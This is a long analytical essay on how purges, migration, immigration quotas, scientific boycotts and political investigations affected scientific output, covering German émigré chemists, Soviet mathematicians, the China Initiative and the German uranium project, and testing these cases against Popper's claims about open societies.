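Moser and colleagues offer several reasons why this estimate is so much larger than 31 percent. The United States may not have received the strongest émigrés, since many went to Britain first, and Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent. American antisemitism also kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields, and a simple comparison would understate their contribution if they ended up in fields with poor prospects. Errors in identifying the émigrés' fields would also pull the simple estimate towards zero. The instrument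 measures the effect only in fields where émigrés patented because dismissed chemists had worked there before, and the effect may have been unusually large there.

Chance could explain much of the gap too. Judging by the standard errors, the 95 percent ranges overlap a lot, at roughly 16 to 47 percent for the simple estimate and 23 to 118 percent for the instrumental one. Both estimates are of what the émigrés actually achieved, not what they might have achieved in a more welcoming country, so the difference between 31 and 71 percent does not measure how much American antisemitism held them back.

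Earlier trends are a more serious worry. The gap between the two groups of fields was steady before 1933, which is reassuring, but it then widened slowly and was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. Moser and colleagues tested whether the result holds if each field continues along its own straight-line trend from before 1933. For the émigrés' fields, the estimates stay about the same, but the margins of error grow each year because the method projects 13 years of data almost four decades ahead. Many of the estimates for individual years are no longer statistically significant, although together they still are. For the dismissed chemists' earlier fields, the estimates themselves also fall, and Moser and colleagues accept that their baseline figures may be too high.

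American inventors gained more in fields where émigrés had more patents, which supports a real effect. In fields where émigrés had one patent, the gain was about 17 patents a year, which could be chance. It was 95 a year where they had two and 130 where they had three or more.

But the total is hard to attribute to so few people. An extra 75.4 patents a year in each of 60 fields makes about 4,500, or roughly 3,000 after allowing for patents that appear in more than one class. That is over 100 a year for each of the 26 émigrés, only 13 of whom held any American patents themselves. Moser and colleagues partly answer this by treating the professors as a sign of a much larger migration. They found 34 younger German chemists who also moved to the United States, and 87 percent of this group's patents after 1933 were at least partly in the professors' fields. By 1944, more than 133,000 German Jewish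 refugees had reached the country, and a refugee agency listed about 2,400 of them as academics. Even so, some of the growth in these fields probably had other causes, so the evidence that the émigrés helped American chemistry is stronger than the evidence on how much they helped.

### Newcomers and established researchers

Moser and colleagues found no evidence that the émigrés helped established American chemists by teaching them what they knew. Among 210,410 American inventors who already had a patent before 1933, those who worked mainly in the émigrés' fields did no better afterwards than the others. They did slightly worse in the versions of the analysis that allow for each inventor's career stage.

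The gain came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields. Before 1933, these fields attracted an average of 116 new inventors a year, compared with 175 in the other fields. Afterwards they attracted 179, compared with 163. After all adjustments, the increase was 58 newcomers per field per year. About three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields, so they had not simply moved between branches of German-influenced chemistry. However, some may have come from other areas of science or engineering, which would then have lost them.

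The émigrés' collaborators show how a field can grow in this way. Moser and colleagues found 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré. They had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. Another 154 inventors, who worked with these collaborators but not with the émigrés, had 131 patents before 1933 and 1,529 afterwards. The increases are less dramatic than they look, since many of these people were probably too young to have patented before 1933, and anyone who shares a patent with an émigré has by definition worked in an émigré's field. The two groups together produced fewer patents after 1933 than the main estimate implies for a single year, so most of the estimated gain must have come about in some other way.

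The timing of the gain also fits the idea that it came through newcomers. A professor who arrived in 1935 needed some years to train students, who needed more years to make their own inventions and train others. That could explain why the gain peaked in the 1950s, when the émigrés were retiring. In Germany, by contrast, departments went on hiring weaker people long after the dismissals.

A later wave of émigrés had a less beneficial effect. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran studied what happened when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992. About 30 percent settled in the United States, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

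Soviet mathematics had developed largely on its own. In 1936 the authorities attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on, his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. By the 1980s Soviet and American mathematics had very different strengths. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. A mathematician at Bell Labs suggested to Borjas and Doran that statistics was a politically dangerous choice in the Soviet Union because it involved sensitive data.

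When the borders opened, some American mathematicians therefore faced many new competitors, while others faced almost none. In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* that the visits by Soviet colleagues had been "fantastic". But Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the émigrés went on to publish less and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. Weaker mathematicians in those subjects more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total.

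Established researchers did not benefit in either case. The cases differed mainly in how much room there was for more work. Universities have a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages, so a paper by an émigré could displace one by an American, whereas the patent office can grant as many patents as there are inventions. Students of the Soviet émigrés did better than others at the same universities, much as the chemists' case would suggest. But students of American professors in the affected subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

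Time may also have mattered. Borjas and Doran published their study twenty years after the Soviet collapse, whereas the gain in American chemistry was still growing twenty years after 1933. Their results still show that a country can take in excellent scientists without soon producing much more science. To produce more, it also needs jobs for those scientists and the people they train.

### Purges, migration and democracy

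These studies measure the effects of losing and gaining scientists. None of them tests whether democracies do better science than dictatorships. The German departments that Waldinger compared were all under the same dictatorship until 1945, whether or not they had lost anyone, and the 166 fields in the patent study were all in the same democracy.

These effects should not depend much on the type of government. A democracy that dismissed its best physicists would presumably find them just as hard to replace, and a dictatorship that hired them would benefit from their work and their students. Restoring freedom does not undo the damage quickly, either. West Germany was a democracy for most of the years when the affected departments lagged behind.

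The case for liberal institutions has to be indirect. They might make purges less likely, or make a country better at attracting and using the people whom others drive out. The dismissals are a single purge, so they provide very little evidence of how often closed states purge their scientists.

The United States had a mixed record of attracting people. Refugees needed guarantees from American relatives and visas from consuls who were often unfriendly. After the war began, the government also asked for guarantees of large cash deposits in American banks, and barely 10 percent of the Jews on the waiting lists could qualify. In 1940 it tightened the visa rules again because it feared enemy agents. National immigration quotas kept out still more people.

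Émigrés who got into the United States often met a milder form of the prejudice that had cost them their posts in Germany. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. According to the historian Ute Deichmann, whom Moser and colleagues cite, American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists. Historical accounts suggest that these universities were more willing to hire émigrés in fields where American invention was weak.

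Having many independent employers could partly make up for this. The chemist Arnold Weissberger failed to get a university post in Britain, where he was also judged "unsuitable for industry", and went to work for Kodak in Rochester, New York. Gertrud Kornfeld, an expert on how light drives chemical reactions, also failed to find a post in England. A fellowship from an association of American university women took her to Vienna, and she later moved to the United States and worked with Weissberger at Kodak. But the people who did so well from these second chances were unusual. In a Cato Institute brief, Moser compares the émigrés in the patent study to today's academic superstars, so a country that admitted more scientists of ordinary ability should not expect the same return from each.

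## What happened when liberal states shut people and ideas out

In the 1920s, an elected Congress passed the immigration quotas that kept many refugees out of the United States in the following decade. If expelling or excluding capable researchers harms science under any type of government, it should harm science in democracies too. Economists have measured such harm after the First World War, after the quotas, and during recent American investigations of scientists with ties to China.

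### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 Congress capped yearly immigration from each country at 3 percent of the number of people from that country living in the United States at the 1910 census. In 1924 it lowered the cap to 2 percent and switched to the 1890 census, taken before most immigrants from eastern and southern Europe had arrived. Immigration from Italy fell by more than 90 percent, but immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by only 19 percent. Congress wanted to keep out unskilled workers, so it exempted professors and students.

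The quotas kept out scientists even though they exempted students and professors. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) estimates how many, using a 1956 directory of 82,094 American scientists. Until 1924, about as many scientists had come from eastern and southern Europe as from the north and west. If that ratio had held, another 1,164 would have come from the east and south by 1956, including 670 as students and 122 as professors. The estimate may be too high, because the northern and western group presumably includes scientists who fled Germany after 1933.

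To measure the effect on invention, Moser and her colleagues used keywords to sort physical scientists into 646 fields. They counted 332 fields as exposed to the quotas because scientists in eastern or southern Europe had been active in them beforehand, and used the other 314 for comparison. American scientists' patents rose from 165 a year before the quotas to 847 a year afterwards in the exposed fields, and from 188 to 1,784 in the comparison fields. After adjusting for differences between fields and years, they estimate that patenting in the exposed fields fell by 29 percent relative to the comparison fields. The estimated loss was 51 percent in fields where most of the scientists had worked in eastern and southern Europe, and 22 percent in less exposed fields.

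The two groups had followed similar trends before 1924, and Canadian scientists, whose country passed no quota acts, had no significant overall decline in the exposed fields. Both findings make it less likely that the exposed fields were simply running out of ideas. Canada is an imperfect comparison, though, because it was also very reluctant to admit Jewish refugees in the 1930s.

The estimated size of the loss is harder to believe. Moser and colleagues estimate that 21,674 patents were missing, but the missing immigrants themselves would have produced only about 6 percent of them. Other scientists would have to have produced the rest, about 36 more patents for each of the 568 missing physical scientists, had those immigrants come. Lost collaboration could explain some of this gap. After the United States refused the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős a re-entry visa in 1954, the American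 share of his new co-authors fell from 60 to 24 percent.

Established scientists in the exposed fields also patented about 10 percent less after the quotas. This is surprising because the earlier study of German chemists found that their arrival did not help established American inventors. The data come from a 1956 directory that leaves out most people who had died by then, so the counts for the years before 1924 cover only part of American science. The paper's main estimate of the loss is 29 percent, but its conclusion gives roughly two thirds. The quotas probably reduced American invention, but the exact amount is uncertain.

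The low-skilled workers whom Congress did mean to exclude may also have mattered for invention. Doran and Yoon (2020), in *Immigration and Invention*, found that inventors applied for fewer patents in the cities and industries where the quotas most reduced low-skilled immigration.

### The boycott of German science

The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries, and Allied scientists prolonged the break after the fighting stopped by founding an International Research Council that excluded the defeated countries. In 1919 German scientists could not attend any international conference, and in 1924 and 1925 they were still unwelcome at about half of them. The boycott formally ended in June 1926. Scientists rather than governments organised it, and Germany was a parliamentary republic for most of that time, so academic freedom did not stop researchers in democracies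 from shutting out colleagues in another democracy.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used date stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the First World War, 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to research from home. Scientists cited the other side's older work about as much as before, so the drop probably happened because they did not know about the new papers, not because they refused to cite them out of patriotism.

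The study then compares scientists who had relied on the best research from the other side with those who had relied on the best from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on work from abroad, while American biologists had depended more on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists', or 0.1 standard deviations. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. Scientists cut off from enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations.

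These estimates start in 1914, so they combine the effects of the war and the boycott. Iaria and colleagues allow for disruption that hit a whole field or one side of the war, and their results hold when they leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work. But the estimates cannot show how much harm the boycott would have done in peacetime. The journal delays suggest the war years were the worst.

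The result still matters for strategic races because a country that cuts itself off from a rival's research loses most in the fields where the rival is ahead.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen is the best-known example of a scientist whom a democracy drove to work for a rival. He came from China to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1935, then moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military during the Second World War, and in 1945 it sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

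In 1950, during the anti-communist campaign associated with Senator Joseph McCarthy, the FBI accused Qian of having joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. The government withdrew his security clearance, and when he tried to leave for China, it detained him for two weeks. It then ordered his deportation but would not let him go, because he knew too much about rockets. He lived under restrictions for five years, until the United States allowed him to leave in 1955 during talks about Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official at the time of the accusation, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In 1956, Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy.

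No one can measure how much Qian sped up China's missile programme, because no one can observe how it would have gone without him. The Soviet Union supplied China with rockets and engineers in the late 1950s, and other Western-trained scientists also went back, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later. The United States could spare him more easily, since it had many other rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun's team from Germany. A scientist who leaves a country with many experts for one with few can help the second far more than his departure harms the first.

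### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

By the time the United States again began investigating scientists over ties to China, it depended on such scientists far more than it had in Qian's day. In 2020, students from China on temporary visas earned 17 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 87 percent of such graduates had been staying in the country.

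The Justice Department launched its China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to stop economic espionage. Such espionage was a real problem, but many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. Police arrested the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, had asked universities in August 2018 to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, its known cases involved 214 scientists, and 90 percent of those cases concerned China.

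Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared the life sciences output of 35,140 American researchers who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with that of 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's biomedical papers fell by 2.1 percent relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by 10.1 percent.

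The decline began in 2019, before COVID-19 spread, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. Both facts count against the pandemic as the explanation. The decline was larger in fields with more Chinese collaboration, but lockdowns in China could have produced that pattern too.

The fall in citations may also overstate the harm to the research. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China cited American research less often after 2016. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China to lose, so their citations could fall even if their papers were as good as before.

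Funding fell more than the number of papers. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other foreigners. The first group later received 17.5 percent less federal money a year. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of them were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others.

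Many also changed topic. Those who did lost less money on average, but changing topic did not reduce losses for scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. The study does not separate grants that agencies refused from grants that scientists never applied for. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 45 percent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, so fear probably explains some of the loss.

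The same survey found that 61 percent of 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group formed in response to Chen's arrest commissioned the survey. The sample was not random, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Far fewer left. Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' addresses on 2.3 million papers and found that the number returning to China each year was already several times higher in 2018 than in 2005–10, before the initiative could have had any effect. The number then rose faster in most fields, but returnees were still a very small share of Chinese scientists in America. Better pay and laboratories in China would have attracted some of them anyway.

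The United States may have lost more from students who never came. Flynn and colleagues compared ethnically Chinese students with others, using 129,223 online CVs. They found that after 2016 the ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive.

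These figures begin two years before the China Initiative and also reflect hostile rhetoric, visa restrictions and public opinion, so they do not isolate the Initiative's effect. The study infers ethnicity from names, and people who post their CVs online may not be typical. But the decline also affected people with no professional ties to China and was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states. Both findings fit the explanation that people stayed away because they felt unwelcome.

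It is less clear whether Chinese science suffered too. Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among researchers in China who had relied on American science. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH investigations grew more slowly in both countries, but this correlation doesn't show that the investigations caused the slowdown. If Flynn and colleagues are right, the United States weakened its own science while doing little to slow China's.

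### American research cuts and visa limits in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration went further, affecting far more than researchers with ties to China. By March 2025 it had frozen NIH grants and dismissed staff at the National Science Foundation (Boston University, 2025). In June a federal judge ruled that the NIH had illegally cancelled hundreds of grants, but in August the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the money while the case continued.

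The White House also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress refused. On 23 January 2026, the president signed a law that continued funding for the main science accounts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). The law did not settle how agencies would distribute the money.

The administration also restricted entry. In mid-2025 it paused new student visa interviews, barred students from 25 countries and began screening applicants' social media, according to the editorial *Student hostages in culture war*. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court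 refused to reinstate it (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

The administration then proposed a charge of $103,265 through the ordinary process for making regulations, with public comments open until 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). In September it also renewed the original fee, which the courts were still blocking, and added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

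The frozen grants and dismissals have already happened, but most of the damage to American science is still a forecast. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found that the share of young scientists who thought they would probably stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than six months earlier. That drop is large, but it measures intentions, and the Chinese-origin scientists who thought about leaving during the China Initiative mostly stayed. Papers published in 2026 come largely from projects that began before the cuts, so they would not yet show much of an effect.

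The potential loss is large, because foreign students earned nearly 44 percent of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*. A fall in new students would also be easy to miss at first, because students take years to become independent researchers.

### How soon the mistakes ended

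Liberal states can clearly harm their own science. Popper's argument predicts something else, that they will abandon their mistakes sooner than closed states do.

| Policy | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| National immigration quotas | 1921 | 1965, by act of Congress | 44 years |
| Allied boycott of German scientists | 1919 | June 1926, by the scientists' own council | About 7 years |
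| Action against Qian Xuesen | 1950 | Never reversed; he left in 1955 | – |
| China Initiative | November 2018 | February 2022, by the Justice Department | 3 years 4 months |
| $100,000 fee on H-1B visas | September 2025 | Struck down by a court in June 2026, but the government is still pursuing it | About 9 months |

The quotas are a serious problem for Popper's prediction. Congress had many chances to repeal them, but in 1952 it strengthened them. They lasted more than three times as long as Nazi rule in Germany, although the Nazis' policies ended only with military defeat. Free elections and a free press correct a mistake only if enough voters or officials see it as one, and the quotas may have lasted partly because the people who lost most from them were abroad and could not vote.

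The more recent cases are more encouraging. The China Initiative ended 13 months after a new president took office, when a review concluded that it was "not the right approach" (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). In September 2025 a House committee voted 34–28 for a spending package that included instructions to revive it, but lawmakers dropped the instructions after civil rights groups objected (NextShark, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Elections, courts and organised critics helped undo or block policies, much as Popper would expect.

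Ending a policy may not undo its effects. The fall in Chinese doctoral students began before the China Initiative, so cancelling the initiative may not bring them back. The NIH's inquiries also continued after the Justice Department changed course. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH's director acknowledged only after a six-year probe that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

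All five cases come from democracies, so they don't show whether democracies correct their mistakes faster than dictatorships. That comparison would require dates for similar mistakes in closed states. The corrections took anywhere from months to 44 years, so knowing that a country is a democracy doesn't help much in predicting whether it will correct a particular mistake in time to matter in a race.

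## "Aryan physics" and the German uranium project

Popper expected closed states to hold on to failed doctrines longer than open ones. "Aryan physics" (*Deutsche Physik*) is a useful test, because two Nobel laureates spent years trying to make it the official physics of Nazi Germany. The doctrine's rejection of good ideas and the expulsion of Jewish physicists were different kinds of damage and did not matter equally, although people often blame both for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb.

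### What Lenard and Stark wanted

Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1905 for his work on cathode rays, and Johannes Stark won it in 1919 for discovering how an electric field changes the light atoms give off. Both were experimentalists who struggled with the mathematics of the new physics, and both thought Einstein had stolen their ideas. Lenard had studied how ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of metals, and Einstein won the 1921 prize for explaining the effect. *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2014), traces Lenard's criticism of relativity to 1910 but finds that he made it openly racial only in the 1920s.

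Lenard and Stark taught that a scientist's race shapes his science. They claimed that Germans observed nature patiently and trusted experiments, while Jews spun abstract theories with no basis in experience. They therefore dismissed relativity as a "Jewish fraud" and distrusted much of quantum theory, the new physics of atoms. Lenard went on believing in the ether, an invisible medium that physicists had once thought carried light. Stark never fully accepted quantum theory, although it was the only theory that could explain his own discovery.

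"Aryan physics" was the opposite of Merton's universalism, but Stark applied the doctrine loosely. He approved of Gustav Hertz, an experimentalist with a Jewish grandfather, and attacked theorists who had no Jewish ancestry.

The two men also wanted control of jobs and money. In 1933 Stark became president of the national institute for physics and technology, where he sacked all the Jewish members of the advisory committee. He announced that the institute would take over Germany's scientific journals, but it never did. In 1934 he also became head of the German Research Foundation, which funded much of the country's science, and he cut off its money for theoretical physics. He had to resign in 1936 after wasting the foundation's money on a scheme to extract gold from the moors of southern Germany, and funding for theoretical physics resumed.

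Earlier in 1936 Stark had also hoped to become president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes. The education minister, Bernhard Rust, distrusted Stark because Stark had sided with Rust's rivals in the party. Rust was willing to accept Lenard instead, but Lenard said he was too old.

### The attack on Heisenberg

Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was not Jewish, but he publicly defended relativity. In 1936 he helped draft a letter demanding that Stark and Lenard stop their attacks, and nearly all of the 75 physics professors who received it signed. The next year he accepted an offer to succeed the theorist Arnold Sommerfeld at Munich.

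In July 1937, before Heisenberg could take up the post, Stark attacked him in the SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps*, calling him a "White Jew" and comparing him to Carl von Ossietzky, a dissident whom the Nazis had put in a concentration camp. Heisenberg appealed to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, and threatened to emigrate if Himmler did not clear him. Their mothers knew each other, which helped. The SS bugged Heisenberg's house, put spies in his classes and questioned him several times, then concluded that he was a patriot with no interest in politics.

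Himmler cleared Heisenberg in July 1938. He told the head of the Gestapo that "we cannot afford to lose this man", who could train the next generation. He also hoped that Heisenberg might help with the "cosmic ice" theory, which held that the universe is made mostly of ice. Himmler protected Heisenberg on the condition that he separate scientific results from the politics of the people who found them. In practice this meant not mentioning Einstein, and Heisenberg complied.

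Stark still kept Heisenberg from getting the chair at Munich. In 1939 it went to Wilhelm Müller, an undistinguished mechanical engineer who taught only classical physics. When a colleague complained, the dean replied that the physics of Einstein and Sommerfeld "will indeed no longer be taught at Munich".

The movement lost ground soon afterwards. In November 1940, supporters and opponents of Aryan physics met in Munich and agreed that theoretical physics was a necessary part of physics, that experiments supported special relativity, and that quantum mechanics was the only known way to calculate what atoms do. During the war Heisenberg represented the German office for cultural propaganda on trips to occupied countries (Cassidy, 2000), so the regime no longer treated him as an outcast.

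Hitler had once written approvingly of a "Nordic science", but his government never made Aryan physics official doctrine. Ball argues that Nazi leaders cared about practical results, and that after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 they could see that only the theorists understood the atomic nucleus. Mainstream physicists had also shown that they would work for the regime, so it had little reason to prefer Stark.

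Stark's ban on funding theory lasted about two years, far less than the 44 years of the American immigration quotas. This seems to count against Popper's prediction. The professors' letter was the kind of organised criticism Popper valued, but Stark fell mainly because he was bad at party politics and wasted money. A more skilful politician with the same ideas might have lasted much longer.

### A small project

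Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner had fled to Sweden because Nazi law classed her as Jewish. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what had happened. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor controls this reaction. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate.

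The German army took over uranium research when war began in September 1939. By December, Heisenberg had reported that ordinary uranium could run a reactor and that almost pure uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful explosive. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, count fewer than 100 staff, spread across 22 institutes in 12 cities. Groups working on the same problem never met to compare progress, so they lacked the coordination that Polanyi thought made free science productive.

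The comparison below uses their figures and those in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About 10 million marks | About $2 billion |
| Workforce | Under 100 | About 125,000 at the peak in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | 13,700 kg produced in the whole war | 100,000 kg in one test reactor |
| Heavy water, used to slow neutrons | 1,400 kg in the last experiment | 6,300 kg in one test reactor |

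Depending on how one converts marks into dollars, the American project cost 500 to 1,000 times as much.

### Error, cost or reluctance

The first influential explanation came from Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who led the scientific side of Alsos, the American mission that searched Germany for signs of a bomb. In his 1947 book *Alsos*, he blamed Nazi control of science and the scientists' own incompetence. He also claimed that Heisenberg did not know the difference between a bomb and a reactor, but later withdrew this, according to The New York Review of Books.

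Germany's decision not to use graphite may not have been a blunder either. The Americans used graphite to slow the neutrons in their first reactors, but the Germans rejected it after measurements by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen suggested that it absorbed too many. Popp and colleagues cite later work showing that the measurements, which historians long assumed were wrong, were right for German graphite because it contained more impurities than the American kind.

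The historian Mark Walker rejects Goudsmit's account. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) argues that the Germans did have a weapons programme and knew what they were doing. They made modest progress while Germany seemed to be winning and had no obvious need for a new weapon. In the winter of 1941–42, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the army concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began building on an industrial scale and the war made research in Germany increasingly difficult.

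The army's decision is well documented and looks reasonable given the cost of the American project. Separating uranium required a complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that cost $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used almost 1 percent of American electricity. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have done this.

Walker's claim that the two projects were comparable is less convincing. It may be true of their work on reactors, but it is not true of their work on bombs. In a review of Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the physicist Cameron Reed (2025) points out that by November 1941 British and American reports had covered how much material a bomb needed, how powerful it would be and how to keep it from going off too early. German scientists had written nothing similar.

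The most important of the Allied documents was a short memorandum that Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another émigré, wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. They seriously underestimated the amount of uranium-235 needed, but they got the basic physics right and gave officials something to act on. The German army never asked for an equivalent memorandum, and nobody volunteered one. Popp and colleagues see this lack as the main reason that no bomb project ever started in Germany.

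The cheaper plutonium route also weakens the argument that Germany was simply too poor. The American plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost about $390 million, roughly half of what Germany spent on its V-2 rocket. German scientists knew about this route from June 1940, when an American journal published evidence that a reactor would produce the new element. The army praised its potential in a report of February 1942, but the technical chapters described no work on it. Popp and colleagues think that an all-out effort starting in mid-1940 had a very small chance of producing a few bombs by 1944, but that chance had gone by the time the army made its decision in 1942.

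Popp and de Klerk suggest that the scientists held back on purpose to keep politicians from becoming interested in a bomb. That would explain why nobody studied bomb physics, but so would a lack of interest or a belief that a bomb was years away. In 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, sent the army his own idea for a nuclear explosive made in a reactor, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the scientists were holding back.

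### What the physicists said at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists, including Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. On 6 August the scientists learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the weapon had anything to do with uranium.

Later that evening Heisenberg explained to Hahn how such a bomb would work. He knew that it required uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and that a reactor worked differently. But he badly miscalculated the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He reasoned that a powerful explosion must split about 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission leads to two more, this takes about 80 rounds of doubling, since 2⁸⁰ is roughly 10²⁴. He assumed that a neutron travels 6 centimetres between collisions. If it moves in a random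 direction each time, it will typically end up 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres, from its starting point after 80 steps. He took this as the radius of the uranium and put its weight at about a ton.

*Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) shows that a sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. The method was also wrong. The uranium only has to be large enough that each fission causes at least one more, on average, before the neutrons escape. It does not have to contain a neutron's whole path through 80 rounds of fission. About 70 kilograms was enough for an American uranium bomb.

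Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had "never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Hahn remembered him saying during the war that a bomb would need 50 kilograms, so a firm belief that it would need a ton is unlikely to have deterred the Germans. On 14 August, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a much better calculation. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), attributes much of the confusion to shock and a lack of information about the American bomb. But Heisenberg improved on his answer in about a week, which suggests that he could have done so at any time since 1939 and had not seriously tried.

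The scientists were also looking for excuses. Weizsäcker said they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe it, and a younger physicist, Erich Bagge, privately called the idea absurd. Max von Laue, who was also at Farm Hall but had done no uranium research, later recalled hearing no ethical argument while the group worked out this version of events.

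Some of their other remarks are more useful because they were less flattering to the speakers. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers. Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". Horst Korsching thought that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project in its last years, shouted at him, but Karl Wirtz later agreed with Korsching. These remarks suggest that dictatorship may have hurt the project by making it dangerous to promise a great deal and fail. But Germany spent heavily on the V-2, so this fear did not stop every ambitious project.

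### How much the purge explains

Aryan physics itself probably explains very little. By the time the army made its main decisions about uranium, the movement was losing influence, and Heisenberg, its chief target, was the project's leading theorist. None of the known decisions against a bomb depended on rejecting relativity or quantum theory. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. The movement may have discouraged students from going into theoretical physics, and it certainly hurt physics at Munich, but this would have affected the supply of physicists in the 1940s more than the work of those already trained.

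The loss of people mattered more. The Nazis had dismissed many of Germany's most cited physicists. If more theorists of that quality had remained, one of them might have written something like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Popp and colleagues believe that the physicists who stayed were also capable of writing it. The purge therefore made it less likely, but not impossible, that someone in Germany would ask the right question early.

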